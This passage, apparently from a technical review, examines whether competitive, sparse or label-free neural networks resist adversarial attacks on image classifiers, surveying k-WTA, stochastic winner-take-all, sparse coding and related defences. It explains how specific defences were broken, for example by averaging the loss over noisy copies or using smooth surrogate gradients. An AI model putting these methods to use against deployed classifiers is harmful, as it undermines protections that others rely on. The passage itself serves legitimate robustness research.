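SoftHebb's rule keeps each weight vector near length 1, so the competition stays about as sharp as the researchers set it. Backpropagation can lengthen the weight vectors during training, which sharpens the competition. Training a softmax network by backpropagation with its weight vectors held at length 1 would separate the effect of the learned patterns from the effect of vector length.

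The controls suggest that SoftHebb's protection more plausibly comes from its learned weights than from softmax alone. It could instead depend on combining prototypes of fixed length with a fairly gentle softmax, since none of the three controls has both.

### Activation learning: a claim without an attack

Hongchao Zhou claims in the abstract of *Activation Learning by Local Competitions* that the method is "more secure against adversarial attack". Zhou does not test this with an attack, so the paper has no ε or robust accuracy to compare with SoftHebb's results. Zhou argues instead from the near-zero weights at the edges of the image, described earlier, and from the features' ability to reconstruct the input.

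The argument about the edges is the better of the two, as the toy example with stray background weights shows. The argument about reconstruction depends on the learning rule, which is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, u_j \left( x_i - \sum_k u_k w_{ik} \right)$$

Oja's rule subtracts only what unit $j$ itself accounts for, whereas Zhou's rule subtracts what the whole layer accounts for, so units that represent the same pattern weaken each other's connections. The units compete, but the competition is not winner-take-all, because every unit that responds to an image can learn from it. Zhou considers this an advantage, arguing that a layer with a single active unit may not be able to express enough.

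Zhou shows that the rule approximately minimises the average reconstruction error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\| x - W W^{\top} x \|^2$$

where $W$ is the matrix of all the layer's weights. The smallest possible error is the same as for PCA with the same number of units. Zhou cites earlier work by others for the further step from good reconstruction to resistance against attacks.

That step is doubtful for this network. In Zhou's feature-learning experiment, each layer has 784 units, one for every pixel of the image. PCA with that many components reconstructs the images perfectly, so a fully trained layer should do the same. It should then also reconstruct any perturbation $\delta$ that is a weighted sum of training images, and the size of the layer's response to the perturbation is

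$$\| W^{\top} \delta \|^2 = \delta^{\top} W W^{\top} \delta = \| \delta \|^2$$

The attack passes through at full strength. The layer removes only patterns that the training images can't produce, such as a bright pixel in a corner that is always black. Real training may stop before the layer has learned the rarest patterns, in which case it would remove somewhat more. A layer with fewer units would also remove more, but an attacker who knows the weights can choose a perturbation that the layer keeps.

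Moraitis and colleagues' PCA control is a further reason for caution. In it, PCA features were less robust than SoftHebb's, and Zhou's features cover the same range of patterns as the leading principal components. This evidence is weak because the networks differ in width and activation, but it comes from an actual attack.

Zhou tested two kinds of damage on MNIST, but used a different network from the one that learned features without labels. This two-layer network receives an image together with a coded label. To classify a digit, it tries all ten labels and picks the one that produces the strongest total output. It was trained on images paired with their correct labels, so the test doesn't concern unsupervised features.

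In one test, Zhou blacked out the bottom rows of each digit, and in the other, Zhou drew random lines across it. Lines one pixel wide gave an error rate of about 5.7%, and lines two pixels wide gave 18.5%. On clean images, the two-layer network's error rate was between about 2.3% and 3.5%, depending on whether its training included feedback about mistakes. The network had never seen such lines, so the result for thin lines is respectable. But Zhou does not plot a backpropagated network for comparison, and performance on random lines is weak evidence of robustness to lines chosen by an attacker.

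A proper attack on this network would be easy to run. Its activation function is the absolute value, which has a usable gradient everywhere except at zero. If $\|y(x, l)\|^2$ is the total output for image $x$ with label $l$, PGD could maximise

$$\max_{l' \neq l} \| y(x + \delta, l') \|^2 - \| y(x + \delta, l) \|^2$$

where $l$ is the correct label and $l'$ any wrong one. The attack succeeds as soon as this difference becomes positive.

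## What happened when competition was used as a defence in backpropagated networks?

Some researchers have put competitive activation functions into networks trained on labels by backpropagation and reported large gains in robustness. k-WTA, the best-known of these defences, lost nearly all of its reported robust accuracy once other researchers designed an attack for it. A randomised form of local WTA has better reported results, but they come from its designers, and there are reasons to doubt them.

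These defences use the same labels and learning rule as an ordinary network, so they test the activation function separately from unsupervised learning.

### Jumps as a defence

Xiao and colleagues replaced every ReLU in standard image classifiers with k-WTA and changed nothing else. In each convolutional layer, k-WTA compared the outputs of all filters at all positions and kept only the largest, either 10% or 20% of them in the main tests. Networks that kept less than 20% trained slowly, so for the 10% networks, Xiao and colleagues trained at 20% for 50 epochs and then lowered the rate by half a percentage point every two epochs.

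The defence relies on the jump in the next layer's input when one unit overtakes another. In the earlier example with $k = 2$, the third unit replaced the second at a sum of about 0.6, so the input to the next layer changes by 0.6 times the difference between the third unit's outgoing weights and the second's. ReLU causes no such jump, because a unit switches on at zero. With $k = 1$ the swap would happen at 0.9 and the jump would be larger, which is why Xiao and colleagues expected a lower survival rate to give more protection. Between jumps the network is a linear function of the image, and its gradient is correct but applies only as far as the next jump.

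They also prove that the jumps can be dense. Take a layer of $l$ units with $m$ inputs and random weights, of which a fraction $\gamma$ survive. Let $\beta$ be the squared size of a change to the image, relative to the image's own squared length and ignoring any change that merely rescales it. The set of winners almost certainly changes if

$$l \geq \Omega\left(\frac{m}{\gamma\beta} \log \frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\right)$$

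where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. Wider layers therefore react to smaller changes. The theorem guarantees only that at least one winner changes, though. In a layer with 6,000 winners, exchanging one of them may hardly affect the output. The better evidence for large jumps is a plot of the trained network's loss around a test image, which is jagged where a ReLU network's is smooth.

The same jumps don't ruin training, for two reasons. Xiao and colleagues show that in a wide enough layer, different images share almost no winners, so training can fit one image without disturbing the winners for another. The training loss is also a sum over many images, so it barely changes when a weight update makes the loss jump for a few of them.

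Averaging over many images smooths out the jumps during training. An attacker can weaken the defence in the same way, by averaging over many slightly different copies of a single image.

### The reported gains

The table shows results for ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy measured under five attacks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

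| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, 10% survive | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, 10% survive | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | k-WTA, 10% survive | 76.6% | 55.0% |

On MNIST the effect looked much larger. A small convolutional network with k-WTA and no adversarial training kept 62.2% accuracy at ε = 0.3, compared with 0.0% for the ReLU version.

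Xiao and colleagues looked for one sign of gradient masking, a black-box attack that beats the white-box attacks. They trained two copies of each network from different random starting weights, attacked one copy and tested the other on the resulting images. Without adversarial training, the k-WTA network classified 71.2% of these images correctly, compared with 4.8% for the ReLU network. Their white-box attacks reduced k-WTA's accuracy far more, so they concluded that this sign was absent. They also knew of no smooth function that an attacker could substitute for k-WTA when calculating gradients, and expected the errors of any such function to build up from layer to layer.

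### The attack that removed them

Tramèr and colleagues chose k-WTA as a test case because it was designed to mask gradients. Earlier researchers had treated masking as a fundamental flaw, a view that would have been wrong if the defence had held.

Tramèr and colleagues had several objections to the original tests. The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and there was no plot of accuracy against ε. The transfer test was weaker than it seemed, because two copies of a network trained from different starting weights can differ greatly internally. Most importantly, nobody had tried an attack that queries the network directly. They give the example of an undefended network whose final scores are rounded very finely. Its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, but the rounding makes it no safer, because an attacker can compare the scores of two slightly different images to find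 which way to change the image.

They first ran PGD with 400 steps on the released CIFAR-10 networks. The loss swung up and down instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by luck. They then plotted the network's scores while changing the image by at most 0.1% along a random direction. Even over this range, the scores stayed nearly level, jumped, and then stayed level again.

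A made-up loss curve shows why this defeats PGD. Suppose that as one pixel gets brighter, the loss falls by 0.2 over each stretch of 0.001 and then jumps up by 0.3. The gradient is −200 at almost every point, so PGD darkens the pixel. But the loss rises by a net 0.1 for every 0.001 of brightness, an overall slope of +100, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. Comparing the loss at two points 0.02 apart reveals this upward slope.

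The attack that worked measured the trend in this broader sense. In principle, it replaces the loss at the image with an average over noisy copies:

$$\bar{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(x + \delta,\, y)\big]$$

The noise $\delta$ had a standard deviation of 8/255, the same size as the permitted change. Averaging smooths out the individual jumps and leaves a slope that PGD can follow.

It is unclear how Tramèr and colleagues estimated this slope. Their text describes a black-box attack, which would compare losses, but their printed formula averages gradients. Averaging gradients would fail in the made-up example, since nearly all of them are −200. If they did average gradients, those on the real network's level stretches must have pointed roughly the right way on average.

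After 100 steps, the ordinarily trained network's accuracy was 0%, compared with the 13.1% originally reported. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 0.16%, compared with the claimed 50.0%.

The second figure is more damaging because adding k-WTA destroyed the real protection that adversarial training gives with an ordinary ReLU, which is a little over 40% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack that supplies its images. Xiao and colleagues used eight-step PGD, which could not get useful gradients through k-WTA, so the network presumably trained on images that were much easier than the worst ones within the allowed perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of the defences they studied became less robust than adversarial training alone for similar reasons.

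### What other attacks found

AutoAttack also exposed most of the problem, without being adapted to k-WTA. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a k-WTA network with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. The table compares their results for this network with those for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues at nearly the same ε.

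| Attack | k-WTA | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.28% | 87.14% |
| Auto-PGD, usual loss | 39.99% | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, aimed at particular classes | 32.34% | 44.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 20.44% | 53.10% |
| All four combined | 18.50% | 44.04% |

Square Attack doesn't use the gradient and, as expected, is the weakest of the four attacks on the ordinary network. On k-WTA it is the strongest by a wide margin, while FAB doesn't fool the network on a single image. Among the CIFAR-10 networks without random components that Croce and Hein tested, k-WTA is the only one on which Square Attack beat every gradient-based attack. Xiao and colleagues had looked for this sign of masking but missed it because their only black-box attacks were transfer attacks.

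Accuracy was still 18.50% under AutoAttack, but 0.16% under the attack designed for k-WTA. The gap is approximate because the two teams quote different original claims and so may not have tested the same trained network. It is still large enough to show that a competitive network can score well on AutoAttack even when most of its apparent robustness is not real.

Mahmood and colleagues asked a different question: does k-WTA help against an attacker who can't see the network at all? Their attacker trains a small convolutional substitute on the defended network's own answers, with between 1% and 100% of the training images to work from, and attacks it with six different methods. Mahmood and colleagues scored nine defences by

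$$A = D - V$$

where $D$ is the defended network's accuracy on the attacked images and $V$ is that of an undefended network facing the same kind of attack.

For k-WTA, $A$ was close to zero or slightly negative in almost all cases, on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The negative values on CIFAR-10 aren't evidence that k-WTA does harm, because this k-WTA network also had slightly lower clean accuracy, which Mahmood and colleagues attributed to differences between two software libraries. They didn't combine any defence with adversarial training because they wanted to know what each defence contributed by itself.

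Xiao and colleagues' own comparison gave a very different result. When they transferred attacked images from a large pre-trained network, k-WTA without adversarial training kept 62.6% accuracy and ReLU only 18.9%. The two teams used different substitute models, which may explain the gap. Mahmood and colleagues argue that their result is to be expected, because a new activation function that barely changes the network's answers on clean images shouldn't provide security unless it fundamentally alters how the network processes images.

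### Random winners

Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, replaced ReLUs with small blocks of linear units, usually two per block. Instead of always choosing the largest sum, each block draws its winner at random, and a unit with a larger sum has a better chance:

$$P(\text{unit } u \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{h_u}}{\sum_v e^{h_v}}$$

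where $h_u$ is the unit's weighted sum. With sums of 0.9 and 0.6, the block outputs (0.9, 0) about 57% of the time and (0, 0.6) about 43% of the time. To classify an image, the network runs five times and averages the class scores.

The full method adds a second kind of randomness by switching each connection, or each whole block of filters in a convolutional layer, on or off with a probability learned in training. A statistical model called the Indian buffet process encourages the network to use only the connections it needs.

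Panousis and colleagues train the networks on labelled data. Backpropagation requires derivatives, and a random draw has none, so during training they replace the draw with a smooth approximation.

In one set of experiments, the components were added separately. The results below are for MNIST under 500 iterations of PGD at ε = 0.3, without adversarial training.

| Activation | What is random | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
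|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Nothing | 99.2% | 8.2% |
| Local WTA | Nothing | 99.3% | 30.2% |
| Local WTA | Connections | 99.4% | 89.0% |
| Local WTA | Winners | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Local WTA | Winners and connections | 99.2% | 93.5% |

Competition without randomness accounts for 22 points of the gain. In another of the four designs they tested, an ensemble of networks, it did worse than ReLU (30.3% against 38.2%). Xiao and colleagues also found little protection in ordinary local WTA, which kept between 0.9% and 4.6% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Most of the benefit in the table appears when randomness is added, and random winners help about as much as random connections. The table doesn't include a ReLU network with random connections, which would show whether competition is needed at all.

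Randomness also weakens PGD unless the attacker averages gradients over many draws. A layer of 100 two-unit blocks has $2^{100}$ possible sets of winners, and each gradient is computed for only one of them. Panousis and colleagues list no averaging in their attack settings for this experiment.

Panousis and colleagues also show how the class scores for one CIFAR-10 image change during PGD. In the ReLU network, the scores move steadily towards a wrong answer, while in their own network they fluctuate but stay roughly where they were. They conclude that the attacker can't exploit the gradient. That is probably true, but the scores would behave the same way if adversarial images existed and the attack couldn't find them.

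### Does averaging settle it?

Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021) followed up with *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, which combined random winners with adversarial training and used stronger attacks. They dropped the random connections and classified each image with a single run. The table shows results for their largest network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

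| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.26% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 84.30% |
| AutoAttack | 82.60% |
| Auto-PGD, averaging 20 gradients | 82.55% |
| Auto-PGD, loss based on score differences, averaging 20 gradients | 79.00% |

These figures are surprisingly high. The same network with ReLUs, also adversarially trained, had 85.41% clean accuracy and 55.78% under PGD. The best other defence in their AutoAttack comparison reached 65.88%, with extra training data. The gradient averaging follows Croce and Hein's procedure for random networks, which had lowered the reported accuracy of other random defences by more than ten points in seven cases out of nine. Here it lowered accuracy by less than four points.

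That counts in the defence's favour, but there are three reasons to be cautious.

First, the follow-up's averaged results cover the two versions of Auto-PGD but not the version of Square Attack adapted to random networks. Square Attack did the most to reveal k-WTA's weakness. On a random network, lucky draws can mislead it, so Croce and Hein modified it to accept a change only if the change helps on average over 20 runs.

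The second is the number of samples. Averaging $n$ independent gradients reduces their random error by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 4.5 for 20 samples. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 samples against k-WTA, which gives a factor of about 141. An attack on a random network may not need that many, but repeating it with 200 and 2,000 would show whether the network's accuracy keeps falling.

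The third concerns what the averaging leaves out. Let $a_u$ be the weight with which the next layer receives unit $u$, and $p_u$ the unit's probability of winning. A block's average contribution is $\sum_u p_u a_u h_u$, and its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_x \sum_u p_u a_u h_u = \sum_u p_u a_u \nabla_x h_u + \sum_u a_u h_u \nabla_x p_u$$

The first part describes how the image changes the winner's output, and the second describes how it changes each unit's chance of winning. If the attack draws a winner and then treats the choice as fixed, averaging over more samples still recovers only the first part. In the block with sums of 0.9 and 0.6, if the next layer's weights are 1 and −1, raising the stronger unit's sum changes the average contribution at a rate of 0.57 through the first part and 0.37 through the second. The attack would therefore miss about two-fifths of the effect. In a deep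 network, errors like this could change the gradient's direction as well as its size.

The follow-up by Panousis and colleagues describes drawing discrete winners at prediction time, and an attack on that version of the network would have this gap. An attacker could easily close it by running the real network but computing the gradient with the smooth approximation used in training, which does pass on the effect of the image on the winning probabilities. Xiao and colleagues could say that they knew of no smooth substitute for k-WTA, but Panousis and colleagues have already built one for their own network.

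Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but this network lost much less than its ReLU counterpart. Random competition may remove the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness, or the training attack may have been too weak to produce it, as seems to have happened with k-WTA. The designers ran all of these tests themselves, so an attack by an outside team would be the best way to find out which explanation is right.

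### What follows for unsupervised features

The k-WTA results count against the claim that a competitive activation function is robust regardless of the weights. Nothing in this section refutes the separate claim that competition learns robust weights, because every network here learned from labels by backpropagation. Any prototypes they learned weren't the ones that SoftHebb or Krotov and Hopfield's rule would find.

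PGD results from competitive networks can be misleading. On MNIST, the k-WTA network without adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 62.2% at ε = 0.3, while SoftHebb had about 50% at ε = 64/255, or 0.25. By these figures, adding k-WTA to a backpropagated network worked better than learning the features without labels. It would be unwise to trust the k-WTA figure, however, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% when Tramèr and colleagues attacked the k-WTA networks trained on it. They did not attack the MNIST networks, so the MNIST figure has no comparable correction.

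SoftHebb's measured robustness is probably more reliable than k-WTA's. Its softmax is continuous, it has only one hidden layer in which errors could build up, and Moraitis and colleagues attacked it for ten times as many steps as Xiao and colleagues used on MNIST. Its attacked images also contain traces of other digits, which suggests that PGD had a useful gradient to follow, whereas PGD on k-WTA seemed to succeed by chance.

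These are reasons to expect SoftHebb to pass the query-based test that k-WTA failed, but they don't show that it would. A simple first check would be to plot SoftHebb's loss along a few random directions and see whether it is smooth.

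## Is it the competition, the sparsity or the lack of labels that protects?

An unsupervised competitive network differs from an ordinary one in at least three ways that might protect it. Its units compete, few of them respond strongly to any one image, and it learns its features without labels. Of the three, competition has the best evidence of protecting against random noise. Results for deliberate attacks conflict, and one well-known kind of sparse layer did badly against attacks designed to account for it. In the closest thing to a test of removing only the labels, robustness fell.

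### When a winner survives an attack

For hard WTA, we can work out how much protection the competition gives. Suppose unit $k$ wins on image $x$, unit $l$ is a rival, and the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ of at most ε per pixel. The winner's lead becomes

$$(w_k - w_l)\cdot(x+\delta) = (w_k - w_l)\cdot x + (w_k - w_l)\cdot\delta$$

As with a single unit's sum, the most an attacker can take off this lead is ε times the sum of the absolute weight differences, a sum known as the ℓ1 norm. If the units have no biases, $k$ therefore still beats $l$ after any permitted attack as long as

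$$(w_k - w_l)\cdot x > \varepsilon\,\|w_k - w_l\|_1$$

Suppose the winner leads by 1.5 and the two units' weights differ by 0.1 on each of 60 pixels. The L1 norm of the difference is 6, so the winner still wins for perturbations up to ε = 0.25. If the same total squared difference (60 × 0.1² = 0.6) is spread evenly over 600 pixels, each weight difference shrinks to about 0.032, but the norm grows to about 19 and the limit drops to about 0.08.

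This comparison holds the lead at 1.5, which may be unfair to the diffuse prototype, because covering more pixels can also produce a larger lead. Writing $d_i$ for the weight difference $w_{ik} - w_{il}$, the limit is

$$\varepsilon_{\max} = \frac{\sum_i d_i x_i}{\sum_i |d_i|}$$

This limit is a weighted average of pixel brightness. Each pixel counts in proportion to the size of its weight difference, with a minus sign where the rival has the larger weight. A white pixel that favours the winner enters the average as 1 and a black pixel as 0, so weight differences on black pixels lower the limit. A prototype of a whole digit can therefore be as safe as a prototype of one stroke, provided that its weights lie where the ink is.

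The formula gives a conservative limit because it allows the attacker to brighten pixels that are already white. For the toy 7 and 1 used earlier, the limit is 0.41, but the attack on the 7 did not succeed until ε reached 0.59.

Gradient masking can't inflate this kind of guarantee, since calculating it involves no attack. Moraitis and colleagues classified digits by the label of the winning unit. In a classifier of this kind without biases, an image is safe at a given ε if some unit for the correct digit satisfies the inequality against every unit for the other digits. If another unit for the correct digit wins instead, the classification is still correct. Anyone with the trained weights could count the test images that meet this condition to get a lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives only an upper limit.

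The bound gives much less protection to a k-WTA layer, where every winner has to stay ahead of every loser. With thousands of each, at least one winner is nearly always close to a tie with a loser.

### A stable winner can still give a wrong answer

With soft competition, the readout uses every unit's share, so keeping the same winner doesn't guarantee the same answer. Suppose one unit represents a 7 and has a share of 0.56, two units represent a 1 and have 0.22 each, and the readout adds up the shares for each digit. The answer is 7, by 0.56 to 0.44. If an attack changes the shares to 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27, the first unit still has the largest share, but the answer becomes 1, by 0.54 to 0.46. In a layer of 2,000 units, where the winner's share may be below 1%, which unit wins has even less effect on the answer.

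The ℓ1 norm still matters, because it limits how far an attacker can shift the balance between two units. Without biases or rescaling of the image, the ratio of their shares is $b^{(w_k - w_l)\cdot x}$, so an attack can change it by a factor of at most

$$b^{\,\varepsilon\|w_k - w_l\|_1}$$

With base $e$ and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.8 for the weights that differ on 60 pixels and about 6.7 for those that differ on 600.

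In these calculations, robustness is higher when weight differences are sparse, meaning that two prototypes differ on few pixels. The usual sparsity explanation is about sparse activity, where few units respond to each image, and a network can have either kind of sparsity without the other.

### Sparse coding against an attacker who ignores it

Most of the evidence on sparse activity comes from sparse coding, which looks for activations $a$ that rebuild the image from a dictionary $\Phi$ of learned patterns:

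$$\min_a \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \Phi a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j|$$

The second term penalises activity and sets most activations to exactly zero. The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) is a common way to solve the problem. Each unit charges up according to how well its pattern matches the image, and becomes active when it passes the threshold $\lambda$. Active units inhibit others in proportion to the overlap between their patterns. LCA therefore combines sparsity with competition, which makes it hard to tell which of them is responsible for a result.

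In *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples*, Kim, Rego and colleagues passed 1,000 ImageNet photographs through a simulated retina and then an LCA model of the visual cortex, and gave the output to ResNet50, a standard pretrained classifier. They attacked the photographs with PGD.

| Processing before the classifier | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
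| None | 56.0% | 9.5% |
| Strongest smoothing tested | 37.1% | 23.2% |
| Retina model | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| Retina model and sparse coding | 48.8% | 35.4% |
| Retina model, sparse coding and feedback from higher layers | 48.2% | 35.7% |

The retina model accounts for about 21 points of the improvement, and sparse coding adds about 5. The retina model's cells inhibit each other, but the model also samples the image at random over time and sharpens edges, so its share of the gain isn't clearly due to competition either.

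The attack wasn't adaptive. Kim and colleagues calculated it for ResNet50 alone, without accounting for the retina or the sparse code, and then checked whether the altered images still fooled the classifier after processing. They conclude that the model's output is "inherently immune to adversarial examples", which is far too strong, because accuracy still fell by 13 points even under this attack. An attacker who averaged gradients over the retina's randomness would probably do much better.

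### Lateral inhibition and the direction of an attack

Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, give a geometric reason to expect competition to protect a network. An ordinary unit's response depends only on how far the image extends along its weight vector, so a change at right angles to that vector has no effect. In an LCA layer, the same change may excite a competing unit, which inhibits the first and lowers its response. To raise a unit's response, an attacker has to make the image look more like that unit's pattern and less like those of its competitors. Paiton and colleagues predict that attacks on such a network will tend to produce meaningful changes, much like the deflection claimed for SoftHebb.

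The tests used MNIST and small grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The baseline network used leaky ReLUs, which let through a small fraction of each negative sum, and learned entirely from labels. In the other network, an LCA layer trained without labels replaced the first layer. When both networks had 768 units in the first layer and a single classifying layer on top, accuracy on clean MNIST images was 98.40% for the baseline and 98.45% for the LCA network.

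The attack chose a wrong class at random and altered the image until the network gave that class 90% confidence. It had no fixed limit ε on the size of the change, and robustness was measured by how large a change it needed. In all but one of the comparisons, the attack needed a larger change on average to fool the LCA network. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with deeper classifiers. On MNIST, the target digit was usually easier to recognise in the images altered to fool the LCA network, but the altered photographs didn't resemble their target classes.

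This was a white-box attack. Paiton and colleagues checked for gradient masking by inspecting the gradients and repeating the MNIST test with an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches directly for a small change, which gave nearly the same result. They don't report an attack that avoids gradients altogether. They adjusted the networks so that confidence reflected accuracy equally well, then measured the distance to 90% confidence rather than to the first wrong answer, so the result can't be converted into robust accuracy at a given ε.

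The experiment doesn't separate the three explanations, because the LCA network's first layer had competition and sparse activity and was trained without labels, while the baseline's had neither and was trained with labels. In a different test, Paiton and colleagues ran the same LCA weights with and without competition. They found that the competing units responded to fewer natural images, and that those images were closer to the units' own patterns. Attacking both versions would have isolated the effect of competition on robustness.

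The geometry also leaves out the size of the attack, as Paiton and colleagues acknowledge. Lateral inhibition can even make a unit easier to move. Take two dictionary patterns $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ of length 1, with a cosine of $g$ between them. While both units are active, the first settles at

$$a_1 = \frac{\phi_1\cdot x - g\,\phi_2\cdot x - \lambda(1-g)}{1-g^2}$$

The attacker's best move is to add some of the first pattern and subtract some of the second. For a change of a given length, this shifts $a_1$ by up to

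$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-g^2}}$$

times as much as it would shift an uninhibited unit. The factor is 1.15 when $g$ is 0.5 and 2.3 when $g$ is 0.9. Large dictionaries tend to contain many similar patterns, so an attacker may be able to move their activations quite far with a small, well-aimed change.

### Sparse coding against an attacker who knows about it

In LCANets, Teti attacked a convolutional network with full knowledge of its LCA layer and found that sparse coding layers were "not very robust to white-box attacks", contrary to what earlier researchers had supposed. According to Teti, the earlier attacks had used little or no knowledge of the sparse layer. On UCF-101, a collection of video clips of human actions, the LCA network was competitive under a black-box attack but not under a PGD attack that used the whole network.

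This result is strong evidence that sparse activity, lateral competition and label-free dictionaries are not enough, since LCANets had all three. The layer can still help when combined with adversarial training, but the result gives no reason to think it would protect a network by itself.

LCANets++, a later audio version that Teti also worked on, replaced the single sparse layer with several. Its inputs are sounds, so its values of ε can't be compared with those for images.

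| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 86.6% | 43.9% | 38.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| One sparse layer | 93.9% | 26.1% | 2.8% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Several sparse layers | 95.0% | 67.9% | 58.8% | 41.4% | 56.7% |

With one sparse layer, the network was more accurate than the ordinary one on clean sounds and much less robust to PGD. Several sparse layers appear to reverse this, but the bottom row shows two warning signs of gradient masking. Tripling ε barely lowers accuracy under PGD, and at ε = 0.03 FGSM's single step lowers it more than PGD's many steps. The 56.7% accuracy under PGD is probably too high, and the FGSM result shows that true robust accuracy at that ε is at most 41.4%.

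### A sparse encoder that held up better

The strongest case for a sparse, label-free front end comes from Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*. For CIFAR-10, they learned a dictionary of 500 patterns, without labels, from patches of 4 × 4 pixels. The encoder then processes each patch in four steps:

1. Multiply the patch by each pattern to get 500 activations.
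2. Keep the 50 with the largest absolute values, which is a form of k-WTA.
3. Drop each of these at random with a probability of 95%, which leaves 2.5 on average.
4. Set any weak survivors to zero, and reduce the others to their sign, scaled by a fixed number for each pattern.

A decoder turns the result back into an image-sized output, which an ordinary ResNet-32 classifies. The decoder and classifier learn together from clean, labeled images only. The network averages ten random runs to classify each image.

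Step 4 uses the same bound as the winner calculation. An attacker can move an activation by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of its pattern, $\varepsilon\|d\|_1$. Bakiskan and colleagues set the threshold at three times that amount, so no attack can flip the sign of a surviving activation. An activation that starts below $2\varepsilon\|d\|_1$ can't rise above the threshold, and one that starts above $4\varepsilon\|d\|_1$ can't fall below it, though it can still lose its place in the top 50.

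Several adaptive attacks at ε = 8/255 targeted the sparse encoder, averaging 40 gradients per step and replacing the threshold with a smooth function. The white-box version left 61.28% accuracy, but a transfer attack did the most damage, cutting accuracy to 39.53%. It used a second network with the same encoder and a decoder trained to reconstruct the image. Adversarially trained networks of the same design kept between 42.05% and 45.79%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the sparse encoder did better, with 65.45% against 59.46% for the better of the two adversarially trained networks.

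Bakiskan and colleagues also removed one component at a time and retrained the decoder and classifier.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| Without the threshold and signs | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| Without random dropping | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
| Without keeping only the top 50 | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |

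Removing the competition did the most harm, lowering worst-case accuracy by 16 points, from 39.53% to 23.35%. But clean accuracy fell by 14 points too, so much of the loss may reflect a worse classifier. The change also altered the sparsity, because the encoder dropped 95% of 500 activations instead of 95% of 50, which let ten times as many through to the threshold. Keeping 50 activations at random, instead of the largest 50, would have removed the competition while holding the sparsity roughly fixed.

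The row without random dropping is a good example of masking. The white-box attack reduced accuracy by only 0.32 points, while the transfer attack reduced it by 42 points, so the white-box attack alone would have made the network look almost invulnerable.

The complete encoder's 39.53% might also fall further. Bakiskan and colleagues attacked their own defence more seriously than most designers do, but they report no query-based attack, the kind that greatly reduced k-WTA's accuracy. Still, 39.53% is far better than the 0% that Tramèr and colleagues found for k-WTA in an ordinarily trained network. Possible reasons include the label-free dictionary, the guaranteed threshold, the randomness and the difference in attacks.

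### Sparsity, competition and noise

The argument for sparse activity is simpler when the damage is random. Suppose 20 of 1,000 units respond to a pattern, and a readout recognises the pattern if at least 10 of those 20 are active. Noise can silence half of them without causing an error, and the chance that 20 randomly chosen units would include at least 10 of the right ones is about one in 8 trillion. If each pattern instead activated 500 of the 1,000 units and the readout still required half, a random pattern would be accepted about half the time. An attacker doesn't choose units at random, so the tiny probability in the sparse case doesn't show that sparsity protects against attacks.

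Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, studied noise in sparse k-winner networks trained by backpropagation on labelled data. Paiton and colleagues cite their work among the evidence that sparse networks tolerate noise. If networks trained with labels can tolerate noise, the absence of labels can't be necessary for that tolerance. As with LCA, though, choosing the $k$ strongest units produces competition and sparsity together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

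*ConwayNet* (2026) isolates competition somewhat better, by adding lateral inhibition to otherwise ordinary classifiers. At matched clean accuracy, a two-layer network with inhibition withstood noise better than a plain one on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of Japanese characters, mostly when the noise changed some pixels to extreme values. Inhibition made no difference on EMNIST. The gain also depended on when training stopped, because the plain network kept getting more robust with further training, while the inhibited one didn't.

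In another test, a bright square covering 13% of each MNIST digit changed 17.0% of the previously correct answers in convolutional networks with inhibition and 21.3% in those without. This modest gain can't come from removing labels.

Sparsity didn't explain the ranking in Kermani Kolankeh and colleagues' experiment with erased ink. It also doesn't easily explain SoftHebb's robustness, because softmax never sets a unit exactly to zero.

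The benefit could come from the learned patterns or from competition while the network processes an image. Lundquist (2020) found that sparse coding's nonlinear encoding helped classification but its learned dictionary did not. Lundquist also found that sparse coding made classifiers trained on clean images more robust to adversarial examples and fine-grained noise. The dictionary result concerns accuracy and may not carry over to robustness, but it agrees with the experiments in which switching off inhibition made digits with missing ink harder to classify.

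### Does removing the labels help?

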